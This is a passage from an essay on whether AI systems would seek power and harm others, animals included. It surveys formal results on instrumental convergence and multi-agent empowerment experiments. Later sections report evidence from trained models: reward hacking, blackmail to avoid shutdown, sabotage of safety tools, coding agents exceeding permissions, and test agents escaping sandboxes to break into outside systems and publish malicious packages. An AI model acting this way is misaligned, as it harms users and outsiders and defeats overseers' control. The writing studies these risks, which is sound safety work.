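None of this is very reassuring about animals. Cancer researchers routinely give mice tumours, and many people accept it. A language model that had absorbed ordinary human judgments would refuse to experiment on everyone alive, but it might well approve a study on mice without misunderstanding its instructions. Better understanding of human morality could therefore leave the danger much as it was for beings that people disagree about or rarely consider, such as fish or digital minds.

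### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem fails to fill the gap. He objects that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown matters if an AI system is already trying to disempower humanity and someone suggests switching it off, but this gives no reason to think that the system would try to disempower humanity in the first place. Power in the theorem is only an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales would also do better with more power.

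This objection seems correct about the theorem. Turner and colleagues offer the step to harming others as a conjecture, and whether an agent's power reduces the power of others is a separate question. But the objection is reassuring about other beings only in some cases. For example, giving more power to an agent that wants to save whales is good for whales but could be bad for the animals they eat.

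Thorstad's second objection is that the problem may be easy to fix. In the earlier case with 100 endings, 99% of the orderings favour staying on. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 901 states, about 90% of the orderings favour entering it.

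Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that counting one flock of sheep is much like counting another, and would treat all of Dreamland as a single dull ending. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but he argues that if adding hundreds of states makes no difference to the agent, then counting states is also a poor way to learn whether it would accept shutdown.

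Part of the original argument still holds for the system by the river. Its goal is theorems, and neither Dreamland nor shutdown contains any, so it would avoid both however many states each contained. Its reason to stay on comes from the content of that goal, and Dreamland is no objection to that. Dreamland does count against the claim that counting states can establish such a reason for most goals, with no assumptions about what the goals are. If Dreamland did work as a fix, it would protect the trout as well as the town, because a system occupied in Dreamland would leave the whole valley alone.

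The third complaint is about shuffling rewards. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. But he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values, so we learn almost nothing about him from the swap. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. The share of shuffles that favor crime has risen from a half to three quarters, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one.

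He thinks the same holds for an AI system with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonable training. Krakovna and Kramar's result about trained agents partly answers the objection, because they shuffle only the rewards of states that never came up in training, but they still assume that every goal that fits the training record is equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency doesn't depend on agents being perfectly optimal, but they too count shuffled settings, so their result doesn't meet the objection either.

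Thorstad's example is persuasive partly because almost everyone's upbringing covers how to treat old ladies. It may not cover how to treat carp, and an AI's training may not cover a kind of digital mind that doesn't exist yet. If swapping the values a system assigns to "a river with trout" and "a river without trout" would have changed nothing in training, it is more reasonable to think the system could have ended up with either assignment. The objection is therefore strongest for the beings designers think about most, and much weaker for others.

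### What an agent with random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random score to how much Sia likes each possible way the world could go. All have the same expected score, and each score is independent of the others. If two actions have different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

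Biases appear once there are three or more actions to choose from. If the scores follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. An action with only one possible result gets that result's score, which may be very high or very low, while an action with four possible results gets an average of their scores. An average is less likely to be extreme, so such an action is less likely to be the best. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with 33% each without bias.

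Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires would make it choose the first. If it keeps its desires, it can get whichever prize it now likes better. If it changes them, it gets the first prize along with its new desires. Sia scores each of these three outcomes by its current desires and compares the better of the first two scores with the third. If all three scores come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

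The bias closest to Turner's result is towards having more choices later. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. With ten prizes, if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, only one of the ten plans takes the first prize. Sia therefore waits on the first day with 90% probability.

But Gallow shows that this is different from wanting to stay alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, because only those plans lead to further choices. So an agent that has random desires and sticks to its plan is much more likely to risk its life than to take the safe option.

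He doubts that any of these biases makes human extinction likely. Other agents force decisions on us, so a world without humans might offer Sia fewer choices. An attempt to eliminate humanity would also depend on how people responded, which leaves a lot to chance. An action can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

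Gallow also distinguishes between whether something is useful to have and whether it is worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he values his time more than the slim chance of getting it. A system that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to develop new technology, because that would delay the milk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point formally. If an agent gains new options without giving anything up, including its old options, the best result it can expect never gets worse. But acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response, so the guarantee no longer applies.

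A reader of Gallow's paper objected that real agents would value similar worlds similarly, so how much they valued one world would reveal a great deal about how much they valued others. This matters a lot for the trout, because an agent with Gallow's random desires would almost certainly care how many trout there were, and would be as likely to prefer a valley with trout as one without. If its only options were to build the dam or leave the river alone, it would be equally likely to choose either. A system that wants only theorems would build the dam to get a single extra theorem. Gallow's result is a good objection to predicting disaster from randomness alone, but it doesn't describe the indifferent agents that threaten animals most.

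### How much power can predict

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for what remains true in the thesis after Gallow's and Thorstad's objections. He agrees that nobody had produced a satisfactory general proof. He describes his random agents less specifically than Gallow does, assuming that swapping the values of two outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely, that no range of goals is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

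Tarsney distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. When an agent chooses between two options, a goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely as not to choose the option that serves it, strictly convergent if more likely than not, and absolutely convergent if almost certain. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of random goals that meets his conditions.

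An agent isn't always more likely to choose the action that gives it more options. In one of his examples, going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of a first outcome, 1/3 of a second and 1/6 of a third. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these lotteries is the same as going up with the first two outcomes swapped, so going down offers an equivalent of going up, plus another lottery. But agents that prefer the first outcome to the second go up, and agents with the opposite preference go down. The two preferences are equally likely, so an agent is as likely to go up as down.

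He also proves that no definition of power can rank all of an agent's options and still predict its choices in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Under option A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three become equally likely. Under option B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and the other three have a chance of 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, while an agent that is hard to please values one at 1 and the other three at 0.

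| Agent | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants the power to avoid a disaster, and the other wants the power to pursue a rare success. If nearly all random goals are like the first agent's, an agent will probably choose A, and if nearly all are like the second's, it will probably choose B. We can't tell which option gives an agent more of the kind of power it wants without knowing more about the goals.

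Tarsney finds that the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an agent that maximises expected value. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so most such agents would be inclined to seek it unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very large downsides. In a world with many strong agents, where none can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous, the thesis may predict rather little. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

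So Tarsney's doubts about prediction are most reassuring for humans where they can still resist. Trout already cannot, because a system that can build a dam has nearly absolute power over their stretch of the river, even if it has very little power over anything else.

### Preferences over whole histories

A more radical objection is that maximising a goal, by itself, implies nothing at all about behaviour. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the robot's next action, and define

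$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the robot would do } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot maximises $U$ perfectly. We could write a similar function for a robot that always shuts itself down or one that acts at random. Anyone who argues that a rational agent will seek power must therefore also assume something about its goal. The two-button problem described earlier is a special case of this, in which goals that ranked complete records favoured death as often as survival.

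Turner accepts the point and replies that the goals people give machines have much more structure. It is easy to write a goal that makes Pac-Man begin by circling the maze anticlockwise if the goal can refer to actions, but much harder if it can refer only to states of the game. Goals about states can still favour giving up power. The obvious example is a goal that values being dead, but few others come to mind.

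A commenter on Turner's work described a chess experiment that illustrates the difference. Programmers had a chess program score positions at random, then matched versions that looked different numbers of moves ahead against each other. The versions that looked further ahead consistently won. They tended to choose moves that left them with more legal moves later, because a high random score was more likely to turn up among many positions than among few. Having many legal moves is also useful in real chess. A program that looked only at its immediate move did not tend to keep more moves available.

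The distinction between a state and a history isn't always clear. One critic pointed out that if a security camera recorded everything an agent did, the recording would be part of the present state, so a goal about states could depend on past actions. Turner answered that an ordinary camera can't record an agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed. The critic also observed that few of the goals that depend on such a record are simple to specify, which seems more useful to both sides. The argument for convergence therefore assumes that people build AI systems with fairly simple goals about results, which is plausible when they build a system to get results.

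People can also try to give a system goals about its own conduct, such as an aversion to seizing power. Tarsney notes that if such aversions can be arbitrarily strong, no instrumental goal is absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so a weaker tendency to seek power may remain. Designers can try to make aversion more likely, though, and Carlsmith expects them to train against any power-seeking they can observe. He thinks this might even teach systems not to consider such plans, but calls it "a delicate dance" because the system would have to pass over plans it could see would work.

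Whether a rule protects other beings depends largely on which conduct it covers. An aversion to taking power from people wouldn't stop a system from damming a river with a town's permission, but a rule against drying out riverbeds would.

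## Does gaining power mean taking it from others?

An agent can become more powerful without making anyone else less so. Tarsney gives an example at the end of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. A group of friends is ordering pizza, and they all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers. Each would also defer to any friend who suggested other toppings. Any of them could therefore bring about any order, so by Tarsney's definition each has absolute power. He expects this to change when people want different things and won't defer, because one person can then get their way only if the others can't stop them. But he leaves open the question of when disempowering others is a convergent goal, which still has to be worked out formally.

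Tarsney's reason is about the ability to block someone. Agents can also compete for the resources they use, and this is the only kind of rivalry that matters for trout, since they can't block the construction of a dam.

### Identical goals and separate worlds

Turner describes two situations at opposite ends of the range. In one, two agents called Ogre and Giant each get a reward for being powerful. Their reward functions are identical, but they compete because each agent's goal is about itself, just as two agents that each get a reward for drinking coffee would both try to secure all the coffee. Most things Ogre might want to do take resources, and Giant will try to keep those resources for its own use, so Ogre could do more if it dethroned Giant. Turner adds that most agents don't want power for its own sake but usually compete for resources in the same way.

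The other situation is a universe split into two halves. People give an AI a goal and place it in the right half, and after that neither half can affect the other. Whatever the AI does, events in the left half add the same amount to its score. It therefore has no reason to kill the people there or seek power over them, even if its goal is badly wrong. Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends on an agent's surroundings as well as its goal.

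A reader replied that an agent alone in its half would still have reason to preserve itself and improve its technology, as Bostrom's thesis predicts. Turner agreed, since his point was only that this does not have to harm anyone. He also acknowledged that the AI might simulate humans and mistreat them.

The separation protects only beings on the other side from the agent. Turner's right half contains no humans, but any trout there would be as exposed to harm as the trout in the valley.

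### Games with a fixed prize

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Stavrianos studies constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. A player's power is the best reward they could expect given what the others are actually doing, averaged over the goals the player might have. Stavrianos proves that the players' powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only if everyone is already making the best possible response to everyone else.

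Suppose two people play rock, paper, scissors for a prize of 1, split if they draw. If both always play rock, either could win every time by switching to paper, so each has a power of 1 and the total is 2. If one starts choosing at random, the other can't expect more than 1/2, and the total falls to 1.5. If both choose at random, the total is 1, the size of the prize. Power becomes scarcer as the players improve, which fits Turner's view that agents will fight over resources only once they are advanced enough.

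In the middle case, the player who starts choosing at random has a power of 1 before and after the change, while the opponent loses half of theirs. So even in a game where one player's winnings are always the other's losses, one player can lose power without the other gaining any.

Most situations are not constant-sum. Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, each has as much power as if that player could choose everyone's actions, like the friends ordering pizza. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up, looks for a general relation between how far players' goals agree and how scarce power is between them. It proposes several ways to measure agreement but doesn't find the relation.

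### A human and an AI on nine squares

Harris and Suo (2022) studied this question experimentally in a series of posts ending with *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. They put two simulated agents, a human and an AI, on a three-by-three grid. Each agent can stand on any of the nine squares, even if the other is already there, so there are 81 joint states. A goal gives each joint state a random number between 0 and 1.

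Training has two stages. The human first learns the best policy for its goal while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had built a capable AI yet. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns the best policy against it. They assume that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and work out each agent's POWER in every joint state. For the human, it is

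$$\text{POWER}_H(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right],$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human's frozen policy, $\pi_A$ is the AI's policy, and the average is over pairs of goals. The formula for one agent used the value of the best possible policy. This one uses the value of the policy the human learned before the AI became capable, so it measures how well the human's old habits work in a world that the AI now dominates. The AI's POWER has the same form, except that its policy really is the best response to the human's.

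Harris and Suo then compare the correlation between the agents' goals with the correlation between their POWERs across the 81 states. If the agents have identical goals, their POWERs are equal in every state, so the correlation between their POWERs is 1. The human has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI is in the centre (0.921) than when their positions are swapped (0.914), because the AI is better placed to pursue their shared goal.

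If the two agents' goals are unrelated, the correlation between their POWERs is about −0.5. States that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are not opposed. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

To see how much agreement would remove the conflict, Harris and Suo mixed the two cases. With a goal correlation of 0.2, for example, the AI gets exactly the human's goal in a fifth of the draws and an unrelated goal in the rest. The correlation between the POWERs reaches zero at about this level of goal correlation. Harris and Suo note that the result depends on how they mixed the goals. An AI with a one in five chance of sharing our goals completely is very different from one that reliably cares about us a little, so the result doesn't show that an AI has to care about humans a fifth as much as they care about themselves. They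 also warn that a correlation can hide the cases that matter most. For example, two goals might agree about most states while the AI's favourite state is one of the worst for the human.

The agents conflict even though they can walk through each other, because each agent's goal depends on where both of them stand. They are like two people in a car who each have a favourite combination of music and temperature, when one controls the radio and the other the heating. If each agent cared only about its own square, the AI couldn't affect the human, just as it couldn't across Turner's divided universe. The system by the river doesn't care where the trout are, so this experiment doesn't explain why it would harm them, and any conflict between them has to come from the physical world.

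The AI's POWER also barely depended on where the human stood. Harris and Suo think this is because the AI can exploit a fixed policy almost perfectly from any starting point. The human's POWER depended on both agents' positions, so if the AI pushed the human out of the centre and into a corner, the human would lose much more than the AI gained by displacing it. Most of the human's loss is a side effect, because the AI benefits mainly from taking the centre itself, not from keeping the human out.

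### When the agents can block each other

In the last post, the agents have unrelated goals and move around a maze with 31 open squares, which gives 961 joint states. Harris and Suo first let them pass through each other, then forbid them to share a square, so that either can block a corridor. They also vary how much the agents care about the future. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs:

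| Agents | Can share a square | Cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents but worsens it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents get in each other's way when they are side by side, so both do better by keeping apart. With far-sighted agents, the AI's POWER is highest when the human is in the maze's dead-end corridor and the AI is close enough to trap the human there. In these states, the human's position matters a good deal to the AI, unlike on the small grid. The effect appeared fairly suddenly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9.

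The AI gains from being able to trap the human, but not necessarily from doing it. In the discussion under the first post, Harris explained that the AI would have to stand at the mouth of the corridor, which limits its own options, and that it has more POWER if it keeps those options. Whether it would trap the human depends on its goal. Harris also pointed out that an agent with a goal like making paperclips would first accumulate POWER and then use it, and might end up with none. So others may lose little while an agent gathers power and a great deal when it uses it. For example, a system that holds a reservoir behind a closed gate might harm few trout until it floods the valley.

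These experiments are evidence of conflicting interests, but the conflicts they show fall far short of catastrophe. A correlation doesn't measure how much anyone loses. In one comparison between short-sighted agents in the maze, the human's POWER was about 4% lower with the AI at a junction (0.653) than with the AI in a corridor (0.680). An agent whose choices made no difference would average 0.5. Nobody in these worlds can die, and resources don't run out. The goals are also uniformly random, so Thorstad's objection about shuffled values applies here too.

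In Harris and Suo's model, the AI also knows the human's policy completely. A reader asked about two agents that want to build exactly the same house but can't see into each other's minds. Each might reason that it must survive for the house to turn out right, start protecting itself and gathering materials, and end up fighting the other over them. Uncertainty could therefore produce conflict even between agents with identical goals, much like the distrust between humans and AI described earlier. Harris and Suo conceded that their model barely covers this case.

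### A trout in the human's place

Harris and Suo present the slower agent as a human, but their formula requires only a policy and a range of goals. It should therefore apply equally well to other animals, such as trout. This is an inference, since they don't discuss animals.

A fixed policy may even describe an animal better than it describes a person. Suppose that trout always return to the same gravel bed to spawn, and the system diverts the river into a new channel half a mile away with equally good gravel. The trout would lose nothing if they chose the best available option and moved, but they would lose everything if they kept returning to the old bed. The formula measures the loss from keeping old habits. This probably overstates what people would lose, because they would notice the change and move, complain or try to switch the system off. It could be about right for an animal with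 rigid habits, although many animals adapt to some extent.

The range of goals would have to change as well. Harris and Suo average over goals that could favour any state, and an agent with such varied goals nearly always has something left to aim for. An average over a trout's few goals would fall much further if the trout lost its river, so the experiments may understate how much an animal can lose.

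### A helper and a bystander

Newer experiments more closely resemble the trout's situation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant that helps one person, the user, while another, the bystander, pursues their own goals nearby. The assistant doesn't know those goals, and the bystander plans routes by a fixed method.

They measure empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. If you can choose between four doors that lead to four different rooms, an observer who knows your choice can predict where you will end up. If all four lead to the same room, knowing your choice doesn't improve the prediction, and your empowerment is zero. Unlike POWER, this measure needs no list of possible goals. The bystander counts as disempowered if their empowerment over the whole episode is lower than it would have been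 with an assistant that acted at random.

The user, the bystander and the assistant share a grid of five squares by five, with walls and with boxes that block the way. Yang and colleagues trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to work out the user's goal and help with it. They also gave the assistants different abilities, with 100 random layouts for each. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered:

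| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Any fall in empowerment counts toward these figures, so an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to hurt them would score about 50%. That makes most of the figures less alarming than they look, but the 96% is much harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements interfered with the user's inferred goal, and that freezing the bystander stopped this. The assistant that increased empowerment already planned for a bystander moving at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them. Both assistants had the same layouts, and so the same opportunities to do harm, which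 suggests that the damage depends heavily on the assistant's goal.

Giving the assistant more ability sometimes reduced harm. The assistant that increased empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when it could move any box than when it could move only the boxes next to it, probably because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

In some layouts, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The user never needed that corner, so the assistant left the box there, which harmed the bystander. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered because they compared the assistant with one acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. If they had compared the assistant with one that never moved, they would have recorded no loss. So whether an agent has taken power from someone can depend on what we think would have happened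 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this kind of harm occurs. Some actions help the user and reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least some minimum amount. If the assistant chooses these actions so much more often than the random assistant does that the total loss exceeds anything the bystander gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up worse off. For example, ten extra choices that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 would outweigh gains of up to 1.5. This is close to saying that the bystander loses when the losses exceed the gains. The theorem doesn't answer Tarsney's question, because it doesn't establish when an agent would have reason to choose those actions so often.

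The user and the bystander were partly rivals on these grids. When Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment, bystanders gained in about half of the layouts where they had previously lost, but the user collected less reward. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) proves a related result for an AI that only gives advice. If the AI can recommend anything a person could do unaided, then as the person relies on it more, the AI's power never falls and what the person can be sure of achieving never rises.

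### Equal and unequal strength

In these set-ups, one side doesn't adapt, or adapts much more slowly than the other. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) let both sides pursue their own empowerment at once. They connected the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent can turn only its own pendulum and tries to keep as much control as possible over that pendulum's angle. Holding the pendulum upright is generally the best way to do this.

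When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon kept the weaker agent's pendulum from rising. When their strengths were similar, both pendulums could end up upright, but each agent then usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have had, so an agent that could dominate was better off doing so. This agrees with the view that a being's strength affects how others treat it, although the strong agent wasn't trying to hold the weak one down. If the stronger agent instead worked to increase the weaker one's empowerment, the weaker one could get its pendulum upright in cases where it would have failed alone.

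Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents, each of which tends to turn in the same direction as its neighbours. With only this tendency, the flock lined up and each agent gradually lost control over its own direction. When every agent tried to keep its own empowerment high, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher, even though each agent pursued only its own. But the agents were seeking control over their own heading, and one agent can turn left without using up anything that another needs to turn right. In a river, by contrast, water used to fill a reservoir is no longer available to the trout downstream.

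An agent's goal can also give it reason to increase other beings' power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot whose only reward is a measure of how well humans could achieve many possible goals. Such a robot would have reason to give people more power, but its measure leaves out other animals, such as trout.

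## Do trained AI systems act on these incentives?

Researchers wrote down the goals that the agents in those experiments pursued. The developers of a large language model decide what to reward during training, but they can't reliably work out the model's resulting goals, if it has any, from the billions of numbers in its network. A theorem about optimal policies is therefore weak evidence about such a model until someone has observed how it behaves.

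### Optimal policies and trained networks

Suppose developers train the theorem-proving system in a computing centre with no river nearby and reward it for each proof. Training strengthens whatever the system did before a reward. If the system never tries anything involving rivers, training can't strengthen a habit of building dams for electricity, and the finished network may be excellent at proofs without ever looking for more power. A search over every possible policy, by contrast, would find one that locates a valley and builds a dam, if that led to more proofs.

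Turner's warning about reward appears in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would rather collect the reward and skip the pizza. Turner doesn't expect training to produce agents like this, because reward can change a network that doesn't represent reward, let alone value it. He later limited the claim to a common family of training methods that make an action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed it.

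Models trained to write code sometimes cheat on a test by typing in the expected answers, which researchers call reward hacking. A model can learn this shortcut without caring about reward for its own sake, just as a pupil who copies homework may have no interest in marks.

Critics reply that a network trained by these methods might learn to work out what earns reward and then aim for it. A more practical reply, which Carlsmith makes in a later essay on when AI systems would seek power, is that companies are trying to build agents that plan for outcomes. Companies very much want automated employees, and a good one has to make complicated plans and carry them out in the real world. Such a system may never care about reward, but the argument about power requires only that it plans for some result and that more resources would help it achieve that result.

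Training can also produce harmful behaviour that the reward didn't require. International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025. A model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat on them, then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained to. An optimal policy for the coding reward would not need to include these behaviours where they earned no reward. A trained model can therefore be safer than the theorems suggest, because it never learned to seek power, but it can also be harmful in ways they don't predict.

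### What an AI would need in order to seek power

Carlsmith lists the conditions that an AI would have to meet before it sought power in the way that worries people:

- It can search for plans, choose between them and carry one through without abandoning it, and its behaviour on that occasion comes from such planning.
- It understands its situation well enough to see how it could get power and what power would be good for, and it actually considers a plan for getting it.
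- It cares at least a little about causing some result in the world, over a long enough period to get the power and use it.
- Its options and motives, taken together, make seeking power more attractive than its best alternative.

How long an agent has matters because it takes time to gain power and benefit from it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might do better with many more computers, but it doesn't have time to break into them.

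Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions about planning and motives, and that more capable ones will probably meet nearly all of them. He is less sure how far ahead they will plan, since few commercial tasks require an unlimited horizon, though the horizon of a task like "help this company grow over the next five years" might be long enough. He is least sure about the final condition, which depends on how winning, failing and staying peaceful compare in his earlier framework.

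Carlsmith's example of that choice is an employee who could steal $10 million by breaking into her company's payment system. Societies discourage theft by making it difficult and by teaching children that it's wrong. He thinks developers can similarly restrict what an AI can do and shape its motivations.

An agent can harm a bystander while meeting very few of these conditions. For example, a program can delete files from the wrong server without having a long-term aim or understanding power. Evidence that AI systems harm outsiders therefore does not by itself show that they seek power. In each case, it helps to ask who was harmed and whether the agent gained.

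### Tests designed to tempt a model

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan, Chan and colleagues built in 2023, was an early attempt to measure the power an agent gains separately from the harm it does to others. It consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes, in which a player can make money, win influence, betray friends or kill rivals while pursuing a game's objectives. Pan and colleagues found some tension between doing well in the games and behaving ethically, but they could also steer agents towards doing less harm while still playing competently. The victims were fictional characters, and the games' writers had decided when betrayal would help the player, so the results are weak evidence of how often it helps elsewhere. Today's models are also far more capable than the ones Pan and colleagues tested.

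In a 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic tested how models act when they face replacement or when their goals conflict with their company's. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Three models from other companies did so in about 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, the models did not misbehave.

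Here the model could gain from harming someone else, since blackmail might keep it running, and the behaviour appeared when there was an incentive for it. But the researchers had put the affair in the inbox and left the model few other ways to protect itself. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This is evidence that the models weren't just playing along with an obvious test, although a model's written conclusion isn't a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour.

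Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, without working out that staying in operation would serve its goal. We should expect a model that imitates stories to misbehave in situations that resemble them, rather than wherever misbehaving would serve its goal.

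The company reports that it has removed the behaviour from newer models. In a follow-up on more recent systems, Anthropic describes subtler failures, including altered records, a hidden change to some code and a mislabelled transcript. In some cases a model protected another model, influenced an evaluation or steered a human colleague against the user's instructions. The task didn't call for this influence, so it comes closer to power-seeking than most of the evidence from current systems. The people harmed were mainly the model's users, whom it misled.

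Models can also harm others when a prompt tells them to pursue only one goal. In some test environments, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the model then seemed more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive other participants. The instruction works much like a proxy objective that omits everyone else's interests, except that the designers omitted them deliberately. The result suggests that a one-sentence instruction can override a model's usual consideration for others, at least when those others are simulated.

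A model can also defy its instructions for other people's sake, so resistance to human authority isn't by itself a sign that a system places no value on people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a constructed scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm and continued after a simulated version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. It also helped an employee blow the whistle. The Bureau questions what such scenarios can prove, while the lead researcher maintains that they expose serious gaps in control.

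### Overstepping in ordinary work

Coding agents sometimes do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents*, as summarised in Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, covers about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. Three of the products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The fourth, OpenHands, which is built around asking permission, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%.

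In the comparison tests, Claude Code overstepped at a rate of 17.1% when the prompt had no line about getting the user's consent, and never when that line was included. An entrenched drive for control would presumably not disappear so easily. It looks more as if the agents assume they have permission when the prompt doesn't mention consent.

The other study, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave three agents 2,208 vague requests about running computer systems. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs broke at least one of the limits in the test scenario. An agent might carry out a deletion correctly but on the wrong server, or change the right server but also change other things. Warnings about the consequences did little to make agents stop when the target was unclear. The harm usually falls on the user or a colleague, and the agent gains nothing it could use later. The requests were vague by design,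 so these rates are not estimates for everyday use.

Figures from monitored use are much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. The monitoring found no long-range strategic deception. The first rate still allows up to 100 cases per million responses, and the figures leave out any cases the monitoring missed.

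### Break-ins during security exercises

The strongest evidence of a model gathering resources comes from security tests that went wrong. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment, broke into several outside computers over five days and reached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agent was apparently looking for the answers to its test. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the disclosure by searching 141,006 of its own test runs, finding three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

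Anthropic published an assessment of the four cases in September. In each, a version of Claude was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which it had to retrieve secret text from a target machine. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. They also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the security filters that Anthropic puts on its released products.

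Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account, and eventually published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used one of them to reach a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

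Money, a phone number and an account were useful to Mythos 5 only as steps towards the flag, so they were purely instrumental goals. The model obtained them at outsiders' expense and used the access it gained. This is roughly what Omohundro's argument predicts for a system whose task seems harmless.

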